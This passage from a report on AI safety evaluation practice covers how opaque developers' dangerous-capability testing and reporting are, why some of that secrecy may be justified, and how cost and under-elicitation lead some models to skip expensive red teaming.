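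Developers can promise more in their policies than readers can check. The 2025 review of safety frameworks credited one policy for linking elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but readers can confirm that effort only if the system card describes it. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit found similar reporting gaps in academic papers.

Some secrecy is justified to avoid helping attackers and to keep test questions out of training data. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. STREAM gives credit for withheld details if the developer explains that they are sensitive and a third party vouches for them.

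Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* also finds that developers' methods and results are often very opaque. Epoch AI accepts that developers may want to limit dangerous information, but doubts that this fully explains the opacity. Publishing a test's time limit, token budget or number of attempts would seldom help an attacker. Anthropic published all three for its RNA and virus-shell tests, so other developers could probably do the same.

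Developers also test and report less because of cost. Anthropic did no expert red teaming and ran no trials with human participants for Opus 5, because it judged that the model did not exceed Mythos 5 and that such work was unlikely to change its risk assessment. Saving expensive tests for the strongest models is sensible if the developer can identify those models correctly. That also depends on elicitation, because an under-elicited model may do badly in cheaper tests and never be given the expensive ones.
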